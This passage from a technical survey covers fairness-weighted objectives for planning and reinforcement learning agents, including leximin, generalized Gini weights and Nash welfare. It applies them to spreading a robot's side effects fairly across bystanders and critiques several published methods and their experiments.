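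The outer loop is the version of leximin that uses sums of the k lowest utilities. Within each round, a binary search tests possible values of the next sum. Each test is a linear programme with one variable for every outcome, which is far too many to write down. Its dual, an equivalent programme with variables and constraints interchanged, has a modest number of variables but a constraint for every outcome. The ellipsoid method solves the dual by repeatedly proposing values for the variables and checking whether they violate any constraint. For this check, the solver finds the outcome with the highest weighted utility, which is the one most likely to violate a constraint. In the office example, the solver would return the front door for some proposed weights and the back door for others. A small linear programme over those two outcomes can then find the 40:60 mixture.

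The total number of calls is at most n(1 + E·log U), where log U is the number of binary-search steps and E is the number of ellipsoid iterations. With ten bystanders, 20 search steps and 1,000 ellipsoid iterations, the bound is 200,010 calls. The number of calls is polynomial, but the computation is slow if each call solves a large planning problem.

An ordinary planner can serve as the solver. For fixed weights cᵢ, the weighted sum of returns is the return for the reward Σ cᵢrᵢ(s, a), so dynamic programming finds a deterministic policy that maximises it. The method works even though the number of deterministic policies is exponential in the number of states.

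If each utility is minus a loss, it is never positive, and Hartman and colleagues leave open whether a similar reduction exists for non-positive utilities. If the planner is exact, I think a designer can avoid this problem by choosing a number M at least as large as any possible loss, setting each utility to M − (bᵢ − Vᵢ), and adding an artificial outcome in which everyone gets zero. Adding the same constant to everyone's utility doesn't affect leximin, and an optimal lottery never uses the artificial outcome. Leaving out the cap at zero is also harmless, because gains can only break ties between policies with the same losses.

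The constant M matters a great deal when the planner is approximate. If the planner always achieves at least 90 per cent of the best weighted sum, the method guarantees a lottery that leximin ranks at least as high as 90 per cent of the best utilities. In the office, with M = 100, the lowest utility under the best policy is 94, 90 per cent of which is 84.6. A robot that always uses the front door leaves Ana with 85, so it meets the guarantee even though her loss is 15 instead of 6.

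The guarantee also constrains little besides the utility of the worst-off. If utilities of (10, 10, 100) are optimal, then (9.1, 9.1, 9.1) counts as a 0.9-approximation, because its smallest utility exceeds 90 per cent of 10 and this decides the leximin comparison. Hartman and colleagues discuss stronger definitions, but found approximations that satisfy them much harder to obtain.

For a model small enough to write down, the direct method in rounds is simpler and much faster. The reduction is worth considering when a specialised planner can exploit structure that a general linear-programming solver would not.

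### Adding the task reward

To combine leximin with the task, the designer can first find the highest possible task reward, R\*, and then add the constraint

Σₛ,ₐ r(s, a) x(s, a) ≥ R\* − δ

to every round. The slack δ is the amount of task reward that the agent may give up to protect bystanders. A final programme can maximise the task reward while keeping everyone's loss fixed. This makes at most n + 2 programmes, and randomised policies that meet the floor still form a convex set. A planner for weighted sums is less suitable here, because the floor makes its problem a constrained one that ordinary dynamic programming doesn't solve.

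*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) applies a similar arrangement to side effects. Several robots have a task as their first objective and reducing joint side effects as their second. Warehouse robots carrying large shelves, for example, may together block a corridor that people need. The method uses one joint penalty for the side effects and does not rank the people affected.

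Rustagi and Saisubramanian also apply the slack differently, using a planning method that allows only actions in each state whose task value is within (1 − γ)δ of the best. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 5, the agent may give up only 0.05 of task value at any one step, so it cannot take a detour that lowers task value by 4. The linear constraint allows that detour because it limits only the total loss.

A floor has two drawbacks. The agent will use the entire slack for even a tiny reduction in the largest loss, and the floor gives bystanders no further protection once the slack is gone. The designer can use the multiplier on the floor constraint to help choose δ, since it measures how much the largest loss would fall if the floor were slightly lower.

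The other drawback is that the floor applies only on average. If the robot earns 10 for delivering the crate and nothing for staying outside, it can meet a floor of 9 by refusing one delivery in ten. This reduces the expected losses from (6, 6, 2, 2) to (5.4, 5.4, 1.8, 1.8), so leximin ranks it higher. A designer who doesn't want this has to forbid the robot from refusing deliveries, or set δ to zero.

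With steep weights, the designer solves only one linear programme and can still trade side effects off against task reward through λ in the ordinary way. For any finite model, some finite ratio between successive weights is enough to give the leximin policy, because a linear programme has an optimum at one of finitely many corners. But the designer can't easily tell how large that ratio must be. In the office example, making each weight half the previous one is enough. If using the front door caused Ana a loss of 1,000 instead of 15, the first weight would have to be more than 100 times the second. The leximin policy would then use the front door about once in 101 deliveries, raising Ana's expected loss from 0 to 9.9 to lower Ben's from 10 to 9.9.

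With weights this steep, the smallest losses may have no effect on the solver's result. Linear-programming solvers typically accept errors of about one part in a million. With a ratio of 82, the fourth weight is only about twice that, so the solver may not distinguish between two policies that differ only in the fourth-largest loss. A designer who wants leximin should therefore solve it in rounds, while one who wants to trade losses off against each other at set rates is better off with gentler weights.

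## Learning a policy from experience

A linear programme needs the transition function, which the designer of an agent for homes or streets rarely knows. Reinforcement learning doesn't need it, because the agent runs many episodes, estimates each party's return from what happens, and adjusts its policy. Rank weights can be used in two standard kinds of method, policy-gradient methods, which adjust the action probabilities directly, and Q-learning methods, which estimate the value of each action and choose the best. The experiments below concern the agent's users, but the algorithms work the same way for bystanders.

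### Weighting each party's gradient by rank

A policy network turns a state into a probability for each action, using adjustable parameters θ. The gradient of party i's expected return with respect to θ is proportional to the average, over the states and actions the agent encounters, of

Aᵢ(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s).

The advantage Aᵢ(s, a) is how much better action a is for party i than the policy's average action in state s. Moving θ along this gradient makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. A second network, the critic, helps estimate the advantages.

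With rank weights, the agent first estimates everyone's expected return, then sorts the parties and multiplies each party's gradient by the weight for its rank. For a side-effect penalty, the direction of the update is

∇R + λ Σ w₍rank of i₎ ∇Vᵢ,

where the sum covers only bystanders below their baseline. A bystander above the baseline drops out because a small change in the policy leaves that person's loss at zero.

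In the office from the previous section, the robot uses the front door with probability p. Suppose Cara now sits near that door. Using the front door causes a loss of 15 for Ana and 3 for Cara, and using the back door causes a loss of 10 for Ben. The expected losses are then 15p for Ana, 10(1 − p) for Ben and 3p for Cara. The weights are 4, 2 and 1.

At p = 0.5, Ana loses the most and Cara the least. Increasing p raises the penalty at a rate of 4·15 − 2·10 + 1·3 = 43, so the robot lowers p. With a step size of 0.001, p falls to 0.457.

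| Updates | p | Ana's loss | Ben's loss | Cara's loss | Slope of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 7.50 | 5.00 | 1.50 | 43 |
| 1 | 0.457 | 6.86 | 5.43 | 1.37 | 43 |
| 2 | 0.414 | 6.21 | 5.86 | 1.24 | 43 |
| 3 | 0.371 | 5.57 | 6.29 | 1.11 | −7 |
| 4 | 0.378 | 5.67 | 6.22 | 1.13 | −7 |

After the third update, Ben loses more than Ana, so their weights swap. The slope becomes 2·15 − 4·10 + 1·3 = −7, and the robot starts to raise p again. By the eighth update p has reached 0.406 and Ana again loses the most, so the ninth update lowers p to 0.363. The policy hovers around p = 0.4, where Ana and Ben each lose 6. The slope never approaches zero, so the designer has to shrink the step size during training for the policy to settle.

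Siddique and colleagues derived this gradient for generalized Gini functions in 2020. They sort the parties by expected return from the start of the episode, which they estimate by averaging the critic's values over stored initial states. Every state therefore gets the same weights during an update, which avoids the dynamic programming error of ranking parties only by their later losses. They added the gradient to two existing methods, advantage actor-critic (A2C) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO limits how far one update can change the action probabilities.

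### Learning a vector of values

Q-learning estimates Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After each step, the agent moves its estimate towards a target, which is the reward it just received plus γ times the value of the best next action. A deep Q-network (DQN) stores these estimates in a neural network.

For several parties, Siddique and colleagues let the network output one number per party for each action. The target is then a list as well:

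r + γQ(s′, a\*), where a\* is the action a′ that maximises W(r + γQ(s′, a′)).

The agent uses W, the generalized Gini function, only to choose a\*. A network that predicted W directly could not build its targets this way, because the penalty for a sum of losses can differ from the sum of their penalties. With weights of 2/3 on the larger loss and 1/3 on the smaller, (6, 0) and (0, 6) each have a penalty of 4, but their sum, (6, 6), has a penalty of 6 rather than 8.

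The agent chooses a\* after it has seen which state s′ followed, so it aggregates each outcome separately and then averages over outcomes. Because W is concave, the average of the aggregates is never higher than the aggregate of the averages. If a coin decides which of two parties receives 10, each outcome has a welfare of 3.33, while the expected returns of (5, 5) have a welfare of 5. Siddique and colleagues therefore say that their DQN optimises only a lower bound on the intended objective. In terms of losses, this is an upper bound on the penalty. The policy gradient doesn't have this problem.

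The vector-valued network also ignores what the parties received before state s, and it always takes a single best action, so it cannot learn to mix the two doors. Its targets can also jump. Suppose the next state offers two actions worth (10, 1) and (1, 10.01) to the two parties. The agent picks the second action, but if its estimate of the first action rises to (10.02, 1), it switches. The first party's part of the target then rises from γ to 10.02γ, although no estimate has changed by more than 0.02.

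### Experiments with two, four and sixteen parties

Siddique and colleagues compared DQN, A2C and PPO with their Gini versions in three simulated domains. They left DQN out of the third domain because that domain has continuous actions. Each rank weight was half the previous one.

| Domain | Parties | What each party receives | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species conservation | Sea otters and the abalone they eat | Scaled population density | 50 |
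| Traffic lights | Four roads meeting at a junction | Minus the total waiting time | 50 |
| Data centre | Sixteen computers sharing a network | Bandwidth, less a deduction for long queues | 20 |

In all three domains, the Gini versions had higher Gini scores than the originals and a lower coefficient of variation (the standard deviation across parties divided by the mean), but somewhat worse average scores. The paper presents the scores in plots without a table, and describes the loss in average score in the traffic domain as limited. In the conservation domain, the conclusions were similar when each weight was a tenth of the one before.

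In the traffic domain, the Gini version of PPO had the best score, while the Gini version of DQN scored lower. Siddique and colleagues suggest that a fair policy may need to randomise there, which DQN cannot do, and that the agent's incomplete view of the junction may also have contributed. In a harder test, the traffic pattern changed between morning, afternoon, evening and night. The Gini version of PPO again had a much higher Gini score than ordinary PPO, but again caused longer average waits.

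This is good evidence that the rank-weighted gradient works with a handful of parties. The data-centre result is less informative about whether it protects everyone, because weights that halve at each rank become very small for the better-off when there are sixteen parties. The best-off computer has 1/32,768 of the weight of the worst-off, and the eight best-off together have about 0.4 per cent of the total.

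### Keeping a record of earlier losses

If the designer ranks realised rather than expected losses, the agent has to know how much each party has already lost in the current episode. One way to avoid keeping this record is to aggregate the rewards at each step and add up the results. The original version of the conservation model did this, according to Siddique and colleagues, by using the smaller of the two species' rewards at each step.

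That shortcut changes the objective. Suppose a robot makes two trips. It can block Ana on the first and Ben on the second, so that each loses 10 in total, or it can get in both people's way on both trips, so that each loses 6 per trip. Adding the largest loss from each trip gives 20 for the first plan and 12 for the second, so the shortcut selects the second plan. But that plan is worse for both people, since each loses 12 in total instead of 10.

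The correct method adds the running totals to the state. Let L be the list of losses so far, ℓ the list of losses at the current step, and P the penalty. At each step the agent pays

P(L + ℓ) − P(L).

These step penalties add up to the penalty on the final losses, because the intermediate terms cancel. With a maximin penalty, the first plan incurs 10 on the first trip and 0 on the second, while the other plan incurs 6 on each. The totals are 10 and 12, so the agent now correctly chooses the first plan. Since the enlarged state and the action determine each step penalty, ordinary reinforcement learning applies. Siddique and colleagues prove this equivalence for Gini welfare in their 2026 work on inference-time alignment. With discounting, the state must also include the current discount factor.

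Including the running totals makes the state space much larger. If each of ten bystanders can have 100 different running totals, every physical state becomes 10²⁰ states. A neural network needs only ten more inputs, but it must generalize to many combinations of losses that did not appear in training.

An example from Fan and colleagues shows how much an agent can lose by not keeping a record of past rewards. Chance first gives a reward of 1 to one of n users. The agent then has to give 1 to every user but one. If it knows who received the first reward, it leaves that user out, and everyone ends up with 1. Without a record, it picks that user with a probability of only 1/n. Otherwise the user it leaves out gets nothing, which makes the Nash welfare zero.

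The same thing can happen with losses. Suppose one of three bystanders has lost 10 by chance, and the robot must impose a loss of 10 on someone. If it has a record of past losses, it can choose at random between the other two, so that nobody loses more than 10. Without a record, it chooses at random among all three and picks the same person a third of the time, so the largest loss averages 13.3. Each person's expected loss is 6.67 in both cases.

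The problem remains hard even with a record. Fan and colleagues prove that maximising expected Nash welfare is APX-hard, which means that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result arbitrarily close to the optimum. They prove this by representing the division of indivisible goods as an MDP. Each state presents one good, and each action gives it to one user, who receives a reward equal to its value. Every run of a policy then produces an allocation, and earlier work had shown that it is hard to find an allocation with even near-optimal Nash welfare.

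The difficulty remains when the model is known and nothing is random, so more experience can't remove it. By contrast, the Nash welfare of expected returns can be maximised efficiently. The hardness theorem is about Nash welfare, so it does not settle how hard the problem is for rank-weighted penalties.

Fan and colleagues also propose a practical method, Welfare Q-Learning. It estimates each user's future return from each action, adds what that user has already received, and chooses the action with the highest welfare. In a simulated taxi service and a resource-gathering world, it achieved higher Nash welfare over 50 runs than fixed weights, alternation between policies that each favour one user, or the same estimates without the rewards already received. It learned more slowly as the number of users grew.

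The method does not guarantee an optimal policy, because its estimates assume that the agent will ignore the record from the next step onwards. Its convergence proof also has a gap, because it relies on a lemma that the update always brings two different tables of estimates closer together. The earlier example with values of (10, 1) and (1, 10.01) contradicts this lemma for Nash welfare too, because two tables that differ by 0.02 can lead to targets that differ by about 9γ.

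### One network for many weights

A designer may want to let users choose the weights after training. In their work on fair Pareto-optimal policies, Siddique and colleagues train a single network for many weight vectors by giving it the weights as input and drawing them at random during training. The method builds on Envelope, an earlier algorithm that does this with each weight tied to a particular objective. One extension adds the accrued rewards to the state, and another also randomises the agent's actions.

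The theoretical argument uses the convex coverage set, which contains the policies that are each optimal for some fixed weights on the parties. The paper's main proposition is that this set always contains an optimal policy for a generalized Gini function. This is true if the set includes randomised policies, but the proof considers only fixed weights that are reorderings of the rank weights, and these may not be enough.

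Consider only Ana and Ben in the office, with rank weights of 2/3 and 1/3. The back door is optimal if Ana's losses get the larger weight, and the front door is optimal if Ben's do. The rank-weighted penalty is 6.67 for the back door and 10 for the front door, but using the front door 40 per cent of the time and the back door otherwise lowers it to 6. This mixture is in the convex coverage set because it ties with both doors when Ben's losses count 1.5 times as much as Ana's. An algorithm that stores one deterministic policy for each weight vector would miss the mixture.

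The paper's example of why accrued rewards matter resembles the earlier one against dynamic programming. Two users have already received rewards of 10 and 0, and the agent can add either (0, 10) or (5, 5). An agent that considers only future rewards chooses (5, 5), although (0, 10) would leave both users with 10.

A policy that always chose (0, 10) in that state would do just as well without any record, although Siddique and colleagues present the example as a case for policies that depend on history. The record compensates for Q-learning's short-sighted choice of actions. For welfare of expected returns, some stationary randomised policy is always good enough.

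The randomising version's update also wrongly averages the welfare scores of the individual actions instead of scoring their average result. In the office, that would mean averaging penalties of 10 and 6.67, so no mixture could score better than the back door. The agent therefore gets no credit for sharing losses through randomisation, although this was the reason for introducing it.

Siddique and colleagues tested the three versions, with five random seeds each, in three domains: the conservation problem, a grid with three kinds of resource, and an online shop advertising seven products. They compared these versions with Envelope and two other methods, GPI-LS and Pareto Conditioned Networks, that learn sets of policies without aiming at fairness. The new versions had the highest Gini scores in all three domains.

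The inequality results are harder to interpret. In the resource domain, GPI-LS and Pareto Conditioned Networks had a low coefficient of variation but collected little. The randomising version had a higher coefficient, which Siddique and colleagues attribute to its larger total and its higher maximum for a single resource. The coefficient can be low simply because everyone received equally little, so it is a poor test for a rule that is supposed to avoid leveling down.

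The paper also reports hypervolume, which measures how good and how varied a set of trade-offs is. The randomising version scored highest in every domain, but its lead was large only in the resource domain, where it scored 24.40 against 17.51 for Envelope in the paper's units. It scored 2.91 against 2.82 for GPI-LS in conservation and 10.62 against 10.55 for Envelope in advertising. Both of those leads were smaller than the reported spreads around its own scores, which were 0.20 and 2.45.

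In a final test with preferences of (0.1, 0.9), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1), the new methods kept the two species more balanced than Envelope did. But rank weights are sorted from largest to smallest, so (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1) produce the same rule. A user can choose how much priority the worse-off species gets, but cannot ask for more otters at the expense of abalone.

### Reshaping a frozen policy

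Retraining an agent whenever the weights change is expensive. The 2026 method of Siddique and colleagues leaves the trained policy π as it is and changes its action probabilities during use. A separate critic, QFair, estimates how much each action will add to welfare, given the state and the accrued rewards. The new probability of action a is proportional to

π(a | s) · exp(η · F(a)),

where F(a) is the action's standardised fairness score and η sets the strength of the adjustment. For example, suppose the original policy chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and their scores are −1 and 1. With η = 1, the probabilities become about 0.35 and 0.65.

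The method needs the original policy's action probabilities and each party's separate reward, including when the agent is in use. The critic must also be trained on episodes in which the agent mostly follows the original policy and occasionally acts at random. The theory justifies the formula as a single improvement step that stays close to the original policy. The critic evaluates each action as if the agent will return to its original behaviour afterwards, so the method doesn't plan a sequence of corrections.

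Standardising the scores makes the two networks easier to combine, but it removes information about how much is at stake. With two actions that aren't equally good, the scores are always −1 and 1, whether the difference in welfare is 0.001 or 100. The adjustment is also weak if the original policy almost never takes the fairer action. With η = 1, a probability of 0.1 per cent rises only to about 0.7 per cent.

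The paper aims to maximise the welfare of expected returns, but its enlarged state and telescoping rewards lead to expected welfare instead. Its equivalence theorem treats the two as the same.

In the conservation domain, the reshaped policies had the lowest inequality and the highest minimum populations over 20 seeds, with competitive total rewards. The harvesting domain was harder. There the agent collects four crops that differ in regrowth speed and value. The averages over five seeds were as follows.

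| Method | Total reward | Smallest crop return | Largest crop return |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 700.3 | 0.01 | 700.2 |
| Reshaped PPO | 804.1 | 0.03 | 723.5 |
| PPO trained on Gini welfare | 483.1 | 52.1 | 203.5 |
| A2C | 599.8 | 0.01 | 599.6 |
| Reshaped A2C | 695.0 | 0.02 | 625.2 |
| A2C trained on Gini welfare | 613.5 | 0.00 | 613.3 |
| DQN | 529.9 | 0.09 | 505.6 |
| Reshaped DQN | 638.9 | 0.22 | 573.6 |
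| DQN trained on Gini welfare | 618.9 | 0.05 | 558.7 |

Reshaping increased the total reward for all three algorithms but left the smallest crop return close to zero. Only PPO trained on Gini welfare raised the smallest return substantially, and it reduced the total by about a third. With halving weights, these averages imply a Gini welfare of about 47 for PPO, between 59 and 64 for reshaped PPO, and between 79 and 87 for PPO trained on Gini welfare. Reshaping therefore raised welfare mostly by improving the returns of crops other than the worst-off.

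The higher totals are a reason for caution about the comparison, because the original policies were trained to maximise total reward and a fairness adjustment could not have increased it if that training had succeeded. Part of the improvement probably comes from correcting weak policies that harvested almost nothing but one crop. Training on the right objective is not always enough either, since A2C trained on Gini welfare still completely neglected at least one crop.

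### How much experience the agent needs

*Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* gives theoretical guarantees for learning in a finite model with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. Its algorithm estimates the transition function and keeps a set of models that are plausible given the data. Before each episode, it plans using the plausible model that allows the highest welfare. If that model is too optimistic, following the plan produces the data needed to correct it.

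The paper measures regret, the total shortfall in welfare over T episodes compared with the best policy. Its bounds, omitting constants and logarithmic factors, are as follows.

| Objective | Regret is at most about | No algorithm can guarantee less than about |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum welfare | H²S√(AT) | √(HSAT) |
| Generalized Gini welfare | H²S√(AT) | √(HSAT) |
| Nash welfare | nHⁿ⁺¹S√(AT) | n(H/2)ⁿ√(SAT) |

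Since the bounds grow with √T, the average shortfall per episode falls towards zero. With 100 times as many episodes, the bound on the average is ten times smaller.

The bounds for Gini welfare don't include n, the number of parties. If every estimated return is within ε of the truth and the weights sum to 1, the estimated Gini welfare is also within ε, however many parties there are. Nash welfare is a product of n returns, each of which can be as large as H, so the same errors can change it by about nHⁿ⁻¹ε. The factor nHⁿ⁻¹ is exactly the ratio between the two upper bounds. Part of the difference is due to scale, because with five parties and ten steps the product can reach 100,000, while Gini welfare can't exceed 10.

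The guarantee for Gini welfare is weak in practice. Each party's return is between 0 and H, so regret cannot exceed HT. The upper bound is below this trivial limit only when T is greater than H²S²A. With ten steps, 100 states and five actions, T must exceed five million episodes.

For side effects, regret also includes the harm the agent causes while it is learning. An agent that must learn by trial that peanuts contaminate a kitchen may injure someone. Training in simulation avoids this only if the simulation represents the bystanders' losses correctly.

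### Steep weights and true leximin

None of these Gini experiments used leximin itself as the objective. Siddique and colleagues describe leximin as the limit in which the ratio between successive weights grows without bound. The largest ratio in their 2020 experiments was 10, with only two parties. With four bystanders, the ratio had to be more than 81 to match leximin's choice between plans B and C.

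Learning with such weights is difficult because returns vary from one episode to the next. With a ratio of 82, the fourth bystander's gradient has about two millionths of the first's weight, so random errors in the first gradient will usually hide it.

Exact comparisons also require a lot of data. Suppose a bystander's loss has a standard deviation of 5 between episodes. After 400 episodes, the standard error of the average is 0.25, which is too large to tell 9.9 from 10. The agent would need 25 million episodes to reduce the standard error to 0.001 and begin to distinguish 9.999 from 10.

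A learning agent could instead follow the rounds of the linear programming method, with some slack in each limit because it never knows the minimum exactly. This avoids extreme weights, but each round requires another training run, and an error in the first limit affects all the later ones.

### From users' rewards to bystanders' losses

These experiments distribute rewards among users, and none of them measures harm to bystanders against a baseline. The rank-weighted gradient should also work for bystanders, since it needs only an estimate of each person's return and its gradient, but those estimates are harder to get. In the simulations, the agent receives a separate reward for every user at every step. A delivery robot receives no such signal from the people it passes, so it would have to rely on guesses about their value functions, as the agents in *Be Considerate* do.

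Reshaping a frozen policy depends even more on those rewards. Siddique and colleagues assume that the policy was originally trained on the sum of the parties' rewards, which guarantees Gini welfare of at least the smallest weight times that sum. A robot's task reward usually leaves out bystanders, so the guarantee does not apply, and a policy that does its task very well can cause them any amount of harm.

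Errors in the estimates also matter more when most people are unaffected. Suppose the robot harms none of 100 bystanders, but its estimate of each person's return has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.25. About half of them will appear to have lost something. The estimated penalty averages about 0.6 under maximin or halving weights, compared with 0.1 under the mean. Steep weights give most of the influence to the person whose return is most underestimated, and that person may change with every update.

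The gridworld with six agents and a doll would be a good place to start testing. Each agent's value function is already known, and the choice of aggregate changes where the first agent leaves the doll. A designer could measure losses from the initial state, train with several sets of rank weights, and check the results against the linear programme. Adding noise to the value functions would then show how large estimation errors must be before they change which agents the penalty protects.
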